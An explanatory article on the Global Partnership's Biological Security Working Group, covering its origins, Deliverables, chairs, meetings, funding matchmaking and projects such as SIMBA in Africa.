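# The Global Partnership's Biological Security Working Group: origins, mandate and working methods

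## Where did the group come from, and what is it meant to do?

The Biological Security Working Group is a body of government experts who coordinate their countries' projects against biological threats. Typical projects secure laboratories that store dangerous organisms, train people to recognise outbreaks, or help governments write the ban on biological weapons into national law. The group belongs to the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the Group of Eight (G8) industrial powers founded in 2002. The Group of Seven (G7) has led the Partnership since 2014, when the other G8 countries expelled Russia over its annexation of Crimea. The Partnership now includes thirty countries and the European Union. All members meet in the Global Partnership Working Group, and the biological group is one of the smaller expert groups under it. Older documents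 use the name Biological Security sub-Working Group.

Biosafety covers accidents, such as a technician infecting herself or an organism escaping from a laboratory, while biosecurity covers the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of organisms, toxins and the knowledge that goes with them. The security aim in the papers of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2013) is to prevent "unauthorised access to and removal of" agents and toxins. The meeting is the yearly conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975. A ventilated cabinet that protects the person working at it is a biosafety measure, while a locked freezer with a log of who opened it is mainly a biosecurity measure. Most laboratories need both kinds, and donors often pay for both in one project.

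### From Kananaskis to Deauville

In June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September, the G8 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, and promised up to $20 billion over ten years to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and the states that shelter them. The United States was to pay half and the others the rest, which gave the Partnership the nickname "10 plus 10 over 10" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction*, 2015). Biology was a small part of the founding text. The leaders called for holding as few dangerous pathogens and toxins as possible, reasoning that terrorists would have less chance of acquiring them if fewer existed (Akbulut, *The G8 Global Partnership*, 2013).

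The money went mostly to other things, and mostly to Russia. In its report on the Partnership for the 2011 summit, the G8 (2011) counted 19,600 tonnes of Russian chemical weapons destroyed, nearly half the stockpile, and 190 of 198 decommissioned nuclear submarines dismantled. Russia and the United States had each committed to disposing of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Members had also funded 4,000 research projects through science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work.

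Individual members ran some biological projects in those years as sidelines. Canada paid for biosafety and biosecurity work in the Kyrgyz Republic, and Japan equipped a laboratory in Afghanistan. In May 2009 the Global Partnership funded the first conference of a biosafety association for Central Asia and the Caucasus. But in its 2007 mid-term review, the Partnership had still listed biosecurity and biosafety among the areas "not fully addressed so far".

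The first step towards changing that came in 2008, at the summit in Hokkaido, Japan. The G8 (2008) agreed that the risks existed worldwide and that the Partnership should run projects worldwide to address them. The leaders wanted members to work out the details separately for nuclear and radiological, chemical, and biological issues. They welcomed the expertise of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the nuclear field and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in the chemical field. Biology has no such standing agency, so the leaders sought expertise "within the BTWC", another abbreviation for the BWC. That gap probably explains part of the later demand for a biological group, since donors had no obvious technical body to organise around.

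Two years later, at Muskoka in Canada, the leaders stopped short of extending the Partnership. They asked their senior experts to evaluate its results and develop options for programmes and financing after 2012, with a focus on nuclear and radiological security, biosecurity, scientist engagement and help with UN Security Council Resolution 1540. (That resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.) In *G-8 Extends WMD Initiative*, Crail cites unnamed diplomats who blamed German opposition. Germany worried about the cost during a recession and doubted whether anyone could tell if money for the new types of project was well spent. That doubt was fair, because the value of a better-run laboratory in a country that no one has attacked is much harder to establish than the number of submarines dismantled.

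German reluctance lasted a year. At Deauville, France, on 27 May 2011, the G8 (2011) extended the Partnership beyond 2012 and adopted the four Muskoka fields as its areas of focus. The leaders set no end date and, unlike in 2002, did not promise a specific sum. Members would decide on funding "on a national, joint, or multilateral basis". A companion paper, *Assessment and Options for Future Programming*, proposed that the renewed Partnership become a mechanism for identifying what help other countries need, at their request, and which members have the skills to give it.

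### The first traces of the group, in 2012

The Deauville declaration made biosecurity a priority without creating a group to pursue it. The Partnership appears never to have published a founding decision or terms of reference for the biological group, so its starting date has to be inferred from passing mentions. The nuclear and radiological group is much better documented. Canada proposed it in a discussion paper in 2012, and members agreed to it the same year. Britain hosted its first meeting in February 2013 and then published its working principles.

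The group's origins go back to 2012, when the United States held the Presidency, meaning that it chaired the Partnership for the calendar year. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's coordinator for threat reduction programmes, chaired the meetings and opened them to wider participation. By her account, which Akbulut relays, members from outside the G8 had until then missed some meetings and behaved "more like observers than participants". Ten international organisations joined the year's first session, in Washington in late January, according to the US State Department's *G-8 Global Partnership Meetings* (2012); none had taken part before. The agenda the US State Department (2012) published for the year consisted of the four Deauville fields and the search for new members.

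The earliest dated evidence of the biological group comes from the next meeting, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 13 and 14 March 2012. Experts who assist the UN committee on Resolution 1540 attended, and their account in the 1540 Committee's *Information Note* (2012) lists two "working group sessions", one on training centres and one on biosecurity. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's food and agriculture agency, the World Organisation for Animal Health, INTERPOL and the BWC's small support unit also attended. Akbulut, who wrote most of his paper in the second half of 2012, uses the group's full name and cites a publication from that year as his source. At the end of its own Presidency, the British government reported that in 2013 it had "continued" the biological group but "established" the nuclear and chemical ones. Its report, the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global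 Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013), is the most detailed early account of the biological group's work.

The group was meeting by 2012, very likely by March, and may have begun informally in the months after Deauville. By December 2012 biology had become prominent enough for Jenkins to host an event in Geneva celebrating the Partnership's work in the field. The US State Department's *Highlighting the Work of the Global Partnership in Countering Biological Threats* (2012) announced the event.

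### The five Deliverables, and a disagreement about their date

The group works towards five agreed aims. The Partnership calls them Deliverables, which is misleading because most of them describe tasks with no end point.

Sources conflict on when members agreed the five Deliverables. *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2017), a paper that all 31 Global Partnership members submitted to a BWC meeting, says that they made biological security a priority in 2011 and adopted the Deliverables in 2012. According to the Global Partnership's *Biological Security* page, members "first agreed" them in 2010, updated them in 2018 and revised them again in 2025.

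There is some evidence for the earlier date. In June 2010, before the Muskoka summit, *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership* (Jenkins 2010) set out what future biosecurity projects should achieve. Its aims included four of the five later Deliverables almost word for word, omitting only the one on treaties and principles. But Jenkins wrote that the Partnership was "considering" these projects and that they would "ideally" meet the aims. The G8 had not yet agreed that the Partnership would continue past 2012.

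The British report is also evidence against 2010. British officials wrote it within two years of the events, and they place the decision "in 2012, under the US G8 Presidency". Most likely, a draft was circulating in 2010, perhaps with some agreement among experts, and the members as a whole adopted the finished list in 2012. 2012 is therefore the best single date for the adoption.

Securing and accounting for dangerous materials is first on the list. This means controlling who enters a laboratory, recording which strains it holds, and reducing the number of places that hold them. Pathogens are hard to account for. A guard can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing what remains, but a thief needs only a trace of a bacterial culture to grow more. That is one reason to keep fewer live stocks. In 2013 the group discussed using modern diagnostics to reduce them, since a laboratory that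 can identify a disease from its genetic material has less need to culture the organism. One of the group's two "flagship" activities that year dealt with the aftermath of rinderpest, a cattle plague eradicated two years earlier whose virus survived in laboratory freezers.

Next comes the aim of having measures in place against the deliberate misuse of biological agents. This is the work of national preparedness: plans, exercises, trained staff, and officials who know whom to call. The other flagship of 2013 belongs here, helping countries build the capacities that the WHO's International Health Regulations require of them. (The Regulations are binding rules on detecting and reporting health emergencies.)

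A separate Deliverable covers recognising an attack quickly, confirming it and responding. This involves ordinary disease surveillance, laboratories that confirm diagnoses, and reporting channels. In 2013 the group focused on the reporting channels. Members wanted information systems that could exchange data with one another and governments to have reason to trust the reports they received.

The aim missing from Jenkins's draft is to strengthen the principles, practices and instruments that forbid biological weapons. Much of this work is legal help, because a state that has joined the BWC still has to make the forbidden acts crimes under its own law. The British report found that such national implementation faced "continuing challenges", with biosecurity among the weakest parts. The work also includes diplomacy. In their joint paper of 2017, for example, the members pressed for a stronger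 programme of work under the BWC after a review conference had failed to agree on one.

The last item on the list is safe and responsible conduct in the life sciences. Members fund teaching, codes of conduct and discussion of dual-use research, which could serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. Jenkins's 2010 version added that such efforts should not slow essential peaceful science. The members left this condition out of the text they adopted, but British officials made the same point in 2013. The officials also said of this area that "Problems will not be resolved, only managed."

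### What the revisions changed

The wording has changed twice. The middle column below comes from an earlier version of the Global Partnership's *Biological Security* page and presumably reflects the 2018 update.

| Aim | Adopted in 2012 | Before the 2025 revision | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials | Secure and account for them | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Measures against deliberate misuse | Prevent, prepare, respond | Prevent, prepare, detect, disrupt | Anticipate, prevent, prepare, detect, investigate, disrupt |
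| Handling an attack | Networks to identify, confirm and respond | Capabilities to identify, confirm or assess, and respond | Capabilities to identify, confirm or assess, attribute and respond |
| Rules | Non-proliferation principles, practices and instruments | BWC named; disarmament and "obligations" added | Counter-terrorism added |
| Conduct of science | Safe and responsible conduct in the biological sciences | Same aim, without the reference to biological sciences | Reference to biological science restored |

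The earlier changes were mostly tidying. "Respond" had appeared twice, and members replaced one instance with "detect and disrupt", which shifted the emphasis to stopping an attack before it succeeds. The November 2025 revision goes further. Anticipating means working ahead of any sign of a plot, for instance by following what new techniques make possible. Investigating means treating a suspicious outbreak as a possible crime, with police and health officials working together and handling samples so that they can serve as evidence. Attributing means establishing who was responsible, which may involve accusing a government. The reference to counter-terrorism brings in duties that states have under instruments other than arms-control treaties.

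Together, the additions move the group's mandate towards policing and forensics, as do two smaller edits to the page. The Partnership has dropped a mention of the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' defences against epidemics, and INTERPOL has replaced Africa's public health agency in the advisory role beside the group's chair. But changes to a web page may not mean much. The health work remains in the text, and members rewrote more than the biological aims that year. The Global Partnership also gave its group on cross-cutting threats a set of common Deliverables in 2025. The new verbs widen the range of skills that the biological group's members may pay for in other countries, but they do not make the group itself an investigator.

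### Why the group pays for ordinary disease surveillance

Every version of the Deliverables refers to deliberate misuse or attack. But much of the work they cover is the kind that health ministries do, and the members wrote in 2017 that they wanted to prevent biological threats "regardless of cause".

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2025) holds that an outbreak follows the same course whether nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist started it, and that the means of detecting and controlling it are "fundamentally the same". A doctor who sees the first patients will not know which of these was the cause. British officials argued in their report on 2013 that attacks are rare, and that a system built only for rare events "will atrophy through lack of use". Staff who report measles or cholera every month will already know which forms, telephone numbers and laboratory to use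 when a less familiar disease appears. A system that handles common diseases also meets a need the recipient country already has, which gives the country a reason to keep it running after the donor leaves.

This argument is strong for the first days of an outbreak and weaker after that. An attacker can choose the strain, the place and the moment, or release an agent in several cities at once. Someone then has to preserve evidence and find the culprit, skills that people do not learn from years of responding to measles. The verbs that members added in 2025, "investigate" and "attribute", cover work that ordinary surveillance leaves out.

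If every useful laboratory contributes to security, nearly any health project can qualify. Akbulut observed that the renewed Partnership as a whole had defined its priorities so broadly that almost any threat reduction effort was eligible. He welcomed this because he expected it to keep the Partnership flexible. British officials also saw breadth as a virtue and urged members to fund measures that "meet a broad set of requirements" without asking too narrowly which budget the money came from. They were probably right about what makes a surveillance system last. But breadth also makes it difficult to say what the spending has achieved against deliberate attack in particular, which is close to what Germany wanted to know in 2010.

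### What the group cannot do

The group cannot bind its members. *Global Partnership States Commit to Biosecurity Actions* (Davenport, 2022) describes the whole Partnership as a "voluntary initiative", and the Foreign & Commonwealth Office called the expert groups "informal" and wrote that the Partnership depends on members' "goodwill and active participation". Under its working principles, the nuclear group is "not a formal decision-making body", does not examine individual project proposals in detail, and sends any recommendation to the full Global Partnership Working Group for approval. The biological group has no published rules of its own, but as another informal group it presumably has no greater powers. The full meeting decides by consensus, and Akbulut notes that this made it easy for Russia to keep the Partnership on the course it preferred during the first decade.

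The group also holds no funds. Under the Deauville formula, each member decides what to fund, alone or with others, and the money stays in national budgets or goes to the organisation that runs a project.

The Deauville declaration and the Deliverables also give the group no right to enter a laboratory or to judge whether a state is keeping its promises under the BWC. Donors have some control over their own projects, because the Kananaskis guidelines require effective monitoring and auditing, but they can enter a site only on terms that the host country accepts. The Partnership ran into this problem early, when Russia and the United States could not agree on access to sensitive nuclear sites in the two years after September 2001. The amount of material receiving security upgrades fell below its earlier level, and money set aside for the upgrades went to other programmes.

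## Who chairs the group and sets its agenda?

The biological group has its own chair, separate from the Partnership's. The Partnership's Presidency changes each January along with the G7's. Britain held it in 2021, followed by Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and, in 2026, France. The presiding country also sets the year's priorities, according to Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*. Four expert groups sit under the full meeting, covering nuclear and radiological threats, biological threats, chemical threats, and threats that cut across all of these (the CBRN group). In the biological group, an adviser from an outside body serves beside the chair as Friend of the Chair.

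### Does the group's chair follow the Presidency?

In November 2026 France held both posts. The Global Partnership website listed it as the biological group's chair, represented by an official of the Secretariat-General for National Defence and Security, which coordinates security policy for the French prime minister. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, provided the Friend of the Chair. In January of that year the Partnership still listed Portugal as chair and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, as Friend. Portugal is not in the G7 and so has never held its Presidency, which shows that the group's chair does not always follow the Partnership's.

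France took over some time before 20 November 2026, probably during that year. In January the website still carried Deliverables that members had replaced two months earlier, so the chair it listed may also have been out of date. It is unclear how long Portugal had served, and the Partnership does not seem to have published a list of earlier chairs. Both versions of the page have the heading "Co-Chairs" above a single country, which could mean that one seat was vacant or that the expert groups share a template.

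The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* page lists two chairs for the CBRN group, the British and French defence ministries, with the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, as Friend. Britain last held the Presidency in 2021. Most likely, members volunteer for these posts and the presiding country often takes one, but no published rule requires it to.

The 2027 handover should be a better test. If the G7 keeps to its usual order, the United States will take over the Partnership in January. Canada and France published their outgoing and incoming messages only in January 2026, so the lack of an announcement by late November means little. If the United States also replaces France in the biological group, that would suggest the group's chair now moves with the Presidency.

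The rotation has broken down once, in 2014, when Russia was due to lead the Partnership but lost its place in the G8 that March. It is unclear who chaired the Partnership for the rest of the year. *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, by the London policy institute Chatham House, dates the rise of biosecurity on the agenda to 2014. Russia's departure may have helped, though biology had been a priority since Deauville.

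### The working year

All members meet twice a year, usually in February and November, for two to four days. The Global Partnership's *Events* page lists Ottawa and Vancouver for 2025, and Paris for both meetings in 2026. Everyone attends the plenary sessions, and the expert groups also meet separately. The biological group did so in Paris in February 2026. The agenda of the plenary and expert sessions there included new risks, practical difficulties with projects and future funding (ISTC, 2026). The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) began as the Moscow science centre that members funded in the first decade. Between meetings, members can exchange sensitive information on a closed web portal.

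Many attendees come from UN bodies or from organisations that carry out projects for donors, rather than from governments. CRDF Global, an American non-profit that carries out such projects, sent two people to Vancouver, where they contributed to the nuclear, chemical and CBRN sessions (CRDF Global, 2025). Canada paid for their travel. These organisations know what works in practice, but they also attend to look for new projects. The ISTC used the Paris meeting for private talks with donors and reported "promising perspectives" for future projects.

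Member states attend less reliably. About 200 people came to the Rome meeting in February 2024, but only about 15 member states, roughly half the membership, were represented, according to ISTC (2024).

### Germany's declaration of 2022

Germany used its Presidency to prioritise biology. Davenport (2022), in *Germany Prioritizes Biosecurity for Global Partnership*, reported that Rüdiger Bohn, a senior German arms control official, promised "special emphasis" on the field. He wanted to continue the Partnership's programme in Africa, look at risks in other regions, and introduce new subjects such as cyber-biosecurity, the protection of a laboratory's computers, data and automated equipment from intruders.

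Members met in Berlin from 5 to 7 October 2022 and issued the Global Partnership's *Declaration on Biological Security* (2022), which has eight "Berlin Lines of Action":

1. Continue biological projects around the world, guided by the Deliverables.
2. Press the coming review conference of the BWC to improve compliance and transparency, with a group of experts to work out the steps.
3. Support a regular review of new science under the BWC, and raise awareness of dual-use research, DNA synthesis and "biological cybersecurity".
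4. Condemn Russian disinformation about members' threat reduction work, and be as open as possible about that work.
5. Support the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons.
6. Intensify the African programme, and encourage countries outside the BWC to join.
7. Take account of gender in designing and running projects.
8. Bring health and security organisations together.

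The review conference, due to open seven weeks later, explains much of this list. A common position of 29 governments and institutions carried more weight there than a German one. Jordan and Kazakhstan, the remaining two members, did not put their names to the text. The third line reflects Bohn's interest in cyber-biosecurity, but his wish to look beyond Africa did not lead to any new regional programme. The declaration has no budget or deadlines, and its first line mostly confirms what members were already doing.

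Twelve years after Germany raised doubts about value for money, Susanne Baumann, a state secretary at the German foreign ministry, accepted at the Berlin conference that "we will never know how many tragedies have been averted". She nevertheless called it "money well spent", given how serious the threat was (Global Partnership's *Conference on Current Biosecurity Challenges* (2022)). Her argument gives no basis for choosing one project over another.

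### Canada's technology strategy and AI

Canada took over the Global Partnership's presidency in 2025 with plans to involve more countries, work on threats that cut across weapon types, and improve how the Partnership runs. In *A Message from Canada as Incoming GP President for 2025* (2025), it also promised to update the governing documents. Members revised the 2002 principles and guidelines in 2025.

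Termorshuizen, the Canadian prime minister's representative for the G7, opened the Ottawa meeting by defining biological threats unusually broadly. In *Global Partnership Working Group* (2025), she argued that recent outbreaks of Marburg virus in Rwanda and Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo "must be recognized as biological proliferation events", because they produce disease samples that someone could use to develop weapons. The risk is real where samples are kept in poorly secured laboratories, but this definition would extend an already broad mandate to almost any outbreak of a dangerous disease.

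She also warned that AI, biotechnology, advanced robotics and 3D printing could "shorten the path" to weapons of mass destruction, and wanted members to find ways of using the same technologies to prevent this. To explore how, Canada held a workshop from 2 to 4 June 2025 with Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions. The workshop brought weapons specialists together with people from AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing. Canada commissioned the Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* (2025) as a background paper for them. The center also runs a project, *EDGE*, to help the Partnership decide which technologies matter most. Because the center is Friend of the Chair in the CBRN group, it advises on an agenda that it also helps to research.

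Wilton Park's workshop report, *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), describes earlier work as "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". The biological work included INTERPOL's BioTracker, which uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats, and the BioPrevail initiative, which encourages companies to make high-containment laboratories easier to sustain in poor countries. Participants thought that large AI companies were at least investing in safeguards, but that smaller firms might not know how their products could help someone make a weapon. They thought open "hackathons", in which outsiders look for flaws, were a poor way to find such dangers because the search itself could reveal something harmful.

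Workshop participants proposed, among other things, continuous monitoring of new technology, a common method of assessing risk, and exercises based on plausible future attacks. They suggested testing and monitoring AI models to keep them from contributing to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also thought AI could help diagnose disease and detect outbreaks early. Wilton Park publishes its workshop reports as a rapporteur's personal interpretation, not as policy.

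Members agreed to more modest steps. By the end of 2025, they had launched a strategy and action plan on these technologies, including AI and gene editing, according to Canada's outgoing message for the Global Partnership. In the new Deliverables for the CBRN group, they also made the benefits and risks of such technologies one of three areas of work.

An 18-month pilot, IMPACT WMD, began in spring 2026. It has three parts, according to the Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD*. Members and technologists first develop a shared vocabulary, then map risks and opportunities through scenario exercises, and finally design possible pilot projects in short "sprints".

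No biological project appears to have come out of the strategy so far. BioTracker predates the strategy, and the sprints are meant to produce designs that a member would still have to fund. Members also placed the pilot under the CBRN group instead of the biological one. This makes sense because a single AI model may cover both chemistry and biology, but the officials who plan biological projects meet in a different session, so someone has to pass the results on to them. The pilot should run until about autumn 2027, well into the next Presidency.

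### France's priorities for 2026

In its welcome statement for the Global Partnership (2026), the French team promised to strengthen how the Partnership is run, approach possible new members and make its work better known. None of these three objectives is specifically biological, but France was chairing the biological group by November, so it may have influenced the group more through that post than through its programme for the Presidency.

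Much of the biological work continues regardless of which country presides. Britain supported the creation of the African programme in 2021, Germany and Japan kept it among their priorities, and Italy continued it in 2024 while adding the financing of weapons programmes as a new theme (Arms Control Today's *Global Partnership Identifies New Priorities*). A presiding country can propose a subject but cannot require other members to fund it, and the number of projects does not closely follow its stated priorities. Members of the whole Partnership supported 153 biosecurity projects in 2024 and "more than 100" in 2025, the year of the new biological Deliverables (Davenport, 2025, *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals*). The total for all fields also fell, from 424 to 344.

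### The Chatham House evaluation

Chatham House carried out the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a whole, which appeared in February 2026. The evaluators were independent of the Partnership's management, but two leading members funded their work, Canada through its threat reduction programme and Britain through its biological security programme.

The reviewers concentrated on how the Partnership's members share information, set priorities, find partners, start and carry out projects, and report results. They also did what the Partnership's summary calls a "high-level" review of 13 projects or groups of projects. The Partnership considers these a representative sample, but its members have run thousands of projects since 2002. A review of this kind can show whether the meetings and procedures function, but not how much safer the projects have made anyone. The summary does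 not assess the biological group separately.

Overall, the evaluators concluded that the Partnership had played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address and remained the body best placed to coordinate such projects. They valued its link with the G7, its informality, its ability to bring many kinds of organisation together, and its commitment to practical projects over several years.

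The evaluators also found that it was falling short of its potential. Some members treat it as a high priority, while others barely take part or attend meetings. Ten countries carried out all 181 projects listed for 2021. More members helped with the 2024 projects, but 13 of the 31 still did not. Funding and leadership are concentrated in a few countries, and much depends on individual champions, so losing one committed official or government could do real damage. The evaluators also criticised the limited continuity between Presidencies, the lack of a single compelling problem that members agree on, and the Partnership's image as a Western body.

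The link with the G7 gives the Partnership political backing, but it also brings in a new chair with new priorities every January. Until recently this affected the biological group less, because Portugal's term did not depend on the G7 calendar. If the group's chair now changes with the Presidency, it will have the same problem. Replacing Africa CDC with INTERPOL also makes the criticism about image harder to answer, because it removed the only African organisation from the group's listed leadership, though Africa CDC is still a partner in the African programme.

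Chatham House made 17 recommendations on policy, membership and participation, public profile, and operations. Canada had already acted on the problem of continuity. In February 2025 Termorshuizen announced plans for a small unit to do the "behind-the-scenes work" of the rotating Presidency, and Canada had set up the Coordination Unit by the end of the year. The unit should help each new chair pick up unfinished business. But Canada was already one of the most active members, and the Partnership will depend on it even more unless others share the work.

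Members promised to respond to each recommendation and prepare a collective reply, and France made acting on the findings a "cornerstone" of its work on governance. On 25 November 2026, nearly three weeks after the year's second full meeting, the Global Partnership's *What's New* page listed the revised papers of three expert groups but no collective reply. Members may have circulated a draft on their closed portal.

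## How is donor money matched with requests for help?

The members' portal also holds project proposals from organisations looking for a donor. The Partnership uses the term "matchmaking" for presenting these proposals to possible funders. Matchmaking covers all weapon types and, if successful, leads to a contract between a government and the organisation that will do the work. Neither the Partnership nor the biological group has a common fund.

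### From a proposal to a contract

Members, international organisations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may all propose projects. According to the Global Partnership's *Matchmaking* page, an outside organisation starts by writing to a contact person. The only official listed works at Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, and general questions go to the Coordination Unit that Canada set up in 2025. If the page is current, Canada still handles much of the daily work under the French Presidency. The public instructions include no form, deadline or selection criteria.

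Members then read the proposals on the portal, but the public cannot see how many are waiting, who sent them, what they would cost or which ones members have turned down. Global Affairs Canada's *Management Response and Action Plan (MRAP)*, the ministry's reply to an outside evaluation of its threat reduction programme, describes matchmaking as a "formalized" part of the regular Working Group process, in which members identify and develop project ideas. Members presumably discuss biological proposals in the biological group, but the Partnership does not appear to publish any account of those discussions.

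Each government decides for itself whether to fund a request. Canada's programme, the best documented, has core funding of C$73.4 million a year, and the ministry says the programme's work must serve Canada's national interest. Other donors probably apply similar tests. A proposal that meets a real need can therefore go unfunded because it fits no donor's priorities.

Personal contact also matters. The *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025), which consultants wrote for Global Affairs Canada, found that new projects typically come from existing relationships and from partners who attend conferences or meetings. The ministry itself says that it identifies "a sizable proportion" of its projects through the Partnership. The two accounts can both be true because many of these relationships form at the Partnership's meetings. But an organisation that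 has only the contact address probably has a poorer chance than one whose staff travel to meetings in Ottawa or Paris twice a year.

The organisations that carry out projects also compete for a limited pool of money, so Global Affairs Canada expects them to be reluctant to share what they have learned. The ministry planned to work with other members to write a guide for proposers by December 2025, drawing on the donors' own experience.

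Once a donor agrees, it signs its own contract. For example, in October 2025 Canada arranged expert advice worth C$209,625 for Southeast Asian governments, with a smaller part for African partners. Global Affairs Canada's *Biological threat reduction in the ASEAN region and Africa* lists the recipient as the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company in Ottawa. Several donors can also support one project. Canada, Britain, the United States and Italy are backing a four-year UN project to bring more African countries into the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and help them apply it.

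Canada made "more effective matchmaking" one of its aims for 2025. In its outgoing message for the Global Partnership at the end of the year, it reported that improvements to the portal had made the process "more efficient and transparent". The message does not describe the improvements or give any figures, such as how long a proposal waits for an answer, and any gain in transparency is limited to members.

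Some secrecy is reasonable, because a proposal to secure a laboratory may describe its weak points. But secrecy also does harm where people already hear that Western governments run hidden laboratories. The Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* presents a study of more than 200 sources from eight countries. Claims about Western-run laboratories were among the most prominent, and Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa were the main targets. Members promised in Berlin in 2022 to be as open as possible about their work, but so far they have been more open about projects under way than about how they choose projects.

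### How a country asks for help

The public invitation to matchmaking is for organisations that carry out projects and does not mention governments that need help. A health ministry outside the Partnership would presumably have to interest a member, or an organisation that can write a proposal, in its request. Its other option is to send a formal request to the UN committee that oversees Resolution 1540.

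The resolution recognises that some states will need help to carry it out, and later resolutions encourage them to tell the committee what they need. UNICRI's *Matchmaking Overview* (2024), a guide from the UN's crime research institute, covers training in export licensing, border controls and the identification of sensitive goods, as well as help with writing national reports, action plans and the request itself. The committee publishes all requests and offers on its website, which makes this route much more open than the Partnership's.

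It is unclear how often such requests lead to a Partnership project. In its 2011 report for the Deauville summit, the G8 said that some of its members had responded to 37 requests, using a format that the committee's experts had developed. The report does not name the members, the requesting countries or the weapon types. A response may be an offer of help, a question or a refusal, so the figure does not show how many requests led to projects. It also predates the first evidence of the biological group, so it cannot be used to measure the group's work.

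Five years later, a UN review of the resolution found what Richard Cupitt of the Stimson Center calls "a broken process" for turning requests into partnerships (*1540 Assistance Support Initiative*). Part of the trouble was that many governments could not get beyond general statements of need to a specific request tied to a lasting national plan, according to the Stimson Center's *The Assistance Support Initiative*. Offers were also hard to find because there was no central list and no single forum where donors and recipients could meet. Both the states seeking help and the bodies offering it have said they are dissatisfied with the process, according to the Stimson Center.

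Biological requests have had a clearer route since 2021, when the 1540 Committee began passing those related to the BWC to the treaty's small support unit in Geneva. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) reports that it has responded to all of them and offered its support. This is better than no reply, but an offer of support from a small office does not fund laboratories. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) was still referring to "pending requests for assistance".

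In 2017, the Stimson Center began building a database, with Canadian funding, of past and present projects that help states control chemical, biological and nuclear materials. A typical entry lists the funder, the organisation doing the work, the recipient, the activities and the duration. An official who wants help with a law on dangerous pathogens can search by region, type of support and kind of risk to find out who has funded similar work. Donors can use the entries to avoid repeating one another's work.

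The database held 986 programmes and projects in 2018 and more than 1,500 by about 2021, from 674 funders and implementing organisations. Global Affairs Canada had set targets of 1,500 projects and 275 providers for the second phase. Cupitt says the center's staff have also worked individually with more than a dozen states to find possible partners, but he does not say how many of those states later received help.

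The database now carries the Partnership's name, and some of its data come from the Partnership's Programming Annex, the yearly list of projects that members report. The Stimson Center's *New Projects from Recent Global Partnership Annexes* describes an update that drew on the Annexes and on catalogues of NGO projects. A project that a donor leaves out of the Annex may also be missing from the database, unless the center learns of it another way. Cupitt calls the result "an imperfect snapshot".

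### SIMBA, from need to result

Donors organised their projects in Africa around an existing African plan. In April 2019, Africa CDC began an initiative to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity in African Union countries, many of which could not meet their duties under the International Health Regulations, the BWC and Resolution 1540. The Global Partnership then worked with the agency to develop the Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA).

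SIMBA has a coordination office at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, but no budget of its own for the projects. The Global Partnership's *Ongoing Projects* describes SIMBA as a platform for aligning the work of members and African partners, and names the government behind each project. The project list carries a warning that it may be incomplete.

One of the larger projects is the Health Security Partnership to Strengthen Disease Surveillance in Africa, which the WHO runs with Africa CDC and the Robert Koch Institute. Canada's first grant to the WHO ran from March 2023 to August 2024 and was worth C$3,722,012, nearly five times the original budget of C$796,500. The money was for studying the gaps in each country, writing national work plans, drafting a regional framework for monitoring high-risk pathogens, and training staff in early warning. Global Affairs Canada's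 *A Health-Security Partnership to Strengthen Disease Surveillance and Epidemic Intelligence in Africa* classes the whole grant as security spending rather than health spending.

The WHO launched the project in July 2023 with Canadian and German support. It started in The Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia. In May 2025 the partners announced a second phase, which adds Rwanda and runs until 2028. Britain joins Canada as a funder for this phase. The Partnership's project list does not give the size of either contribution.

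The most detailed results come from 2026. In May, the Robert Koch Institute installed a powerful workstation and secure data storage at Morocco's national hygiene institute, and upgraded a similar system at a hospital in Tunis. Both laboratories can now analyse pathogen genomes on site. Experts from the Robert Koch Institute trained eight people in Rabat, who practised on influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19, and five in Tunis, who worked on two bacteria that cause hospital infections. In South Africa, equipment funded by the project supports live disease dashboards at the national emergency centre.

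In April, 45 people had met in Johannesburg to review progress. The programme was meant to connect health and security and was almost three years old, but this was its first meeting to bring military and security officials together with public health staff. They discussed how armed forces can help detect outbreaks, guard laboratories and watch borders. According to the Global Partnership, participants agreed that formal coordination between the two sides remained underdeveloped in many countries.

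These results are counts of people, machines and meetings. They make it plausible that the laboratories will identify a dangerous organism sooner, but the Partnership has not published detection times from before and after the project. The Canadian record of the first grant lists the results achieved as "N/A", although the grant has closed.

Canada is also paying C$7.5 million for biosafety and biosecurity work at Africa CDC from February 2025 to March 2028. The legal recipient is the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, a non-profit in Addis Ababa. The money is meant to help Africa CDC carry out its strategic plan, coordinate African governments and train experts in handling the most dangerous pathogens. The funding followed an earlier round of work, and Africa CDC has, with the society's help, reviewed its biosafety and biosecurity work from 2021 to 2025 and set priorities up to 2030.

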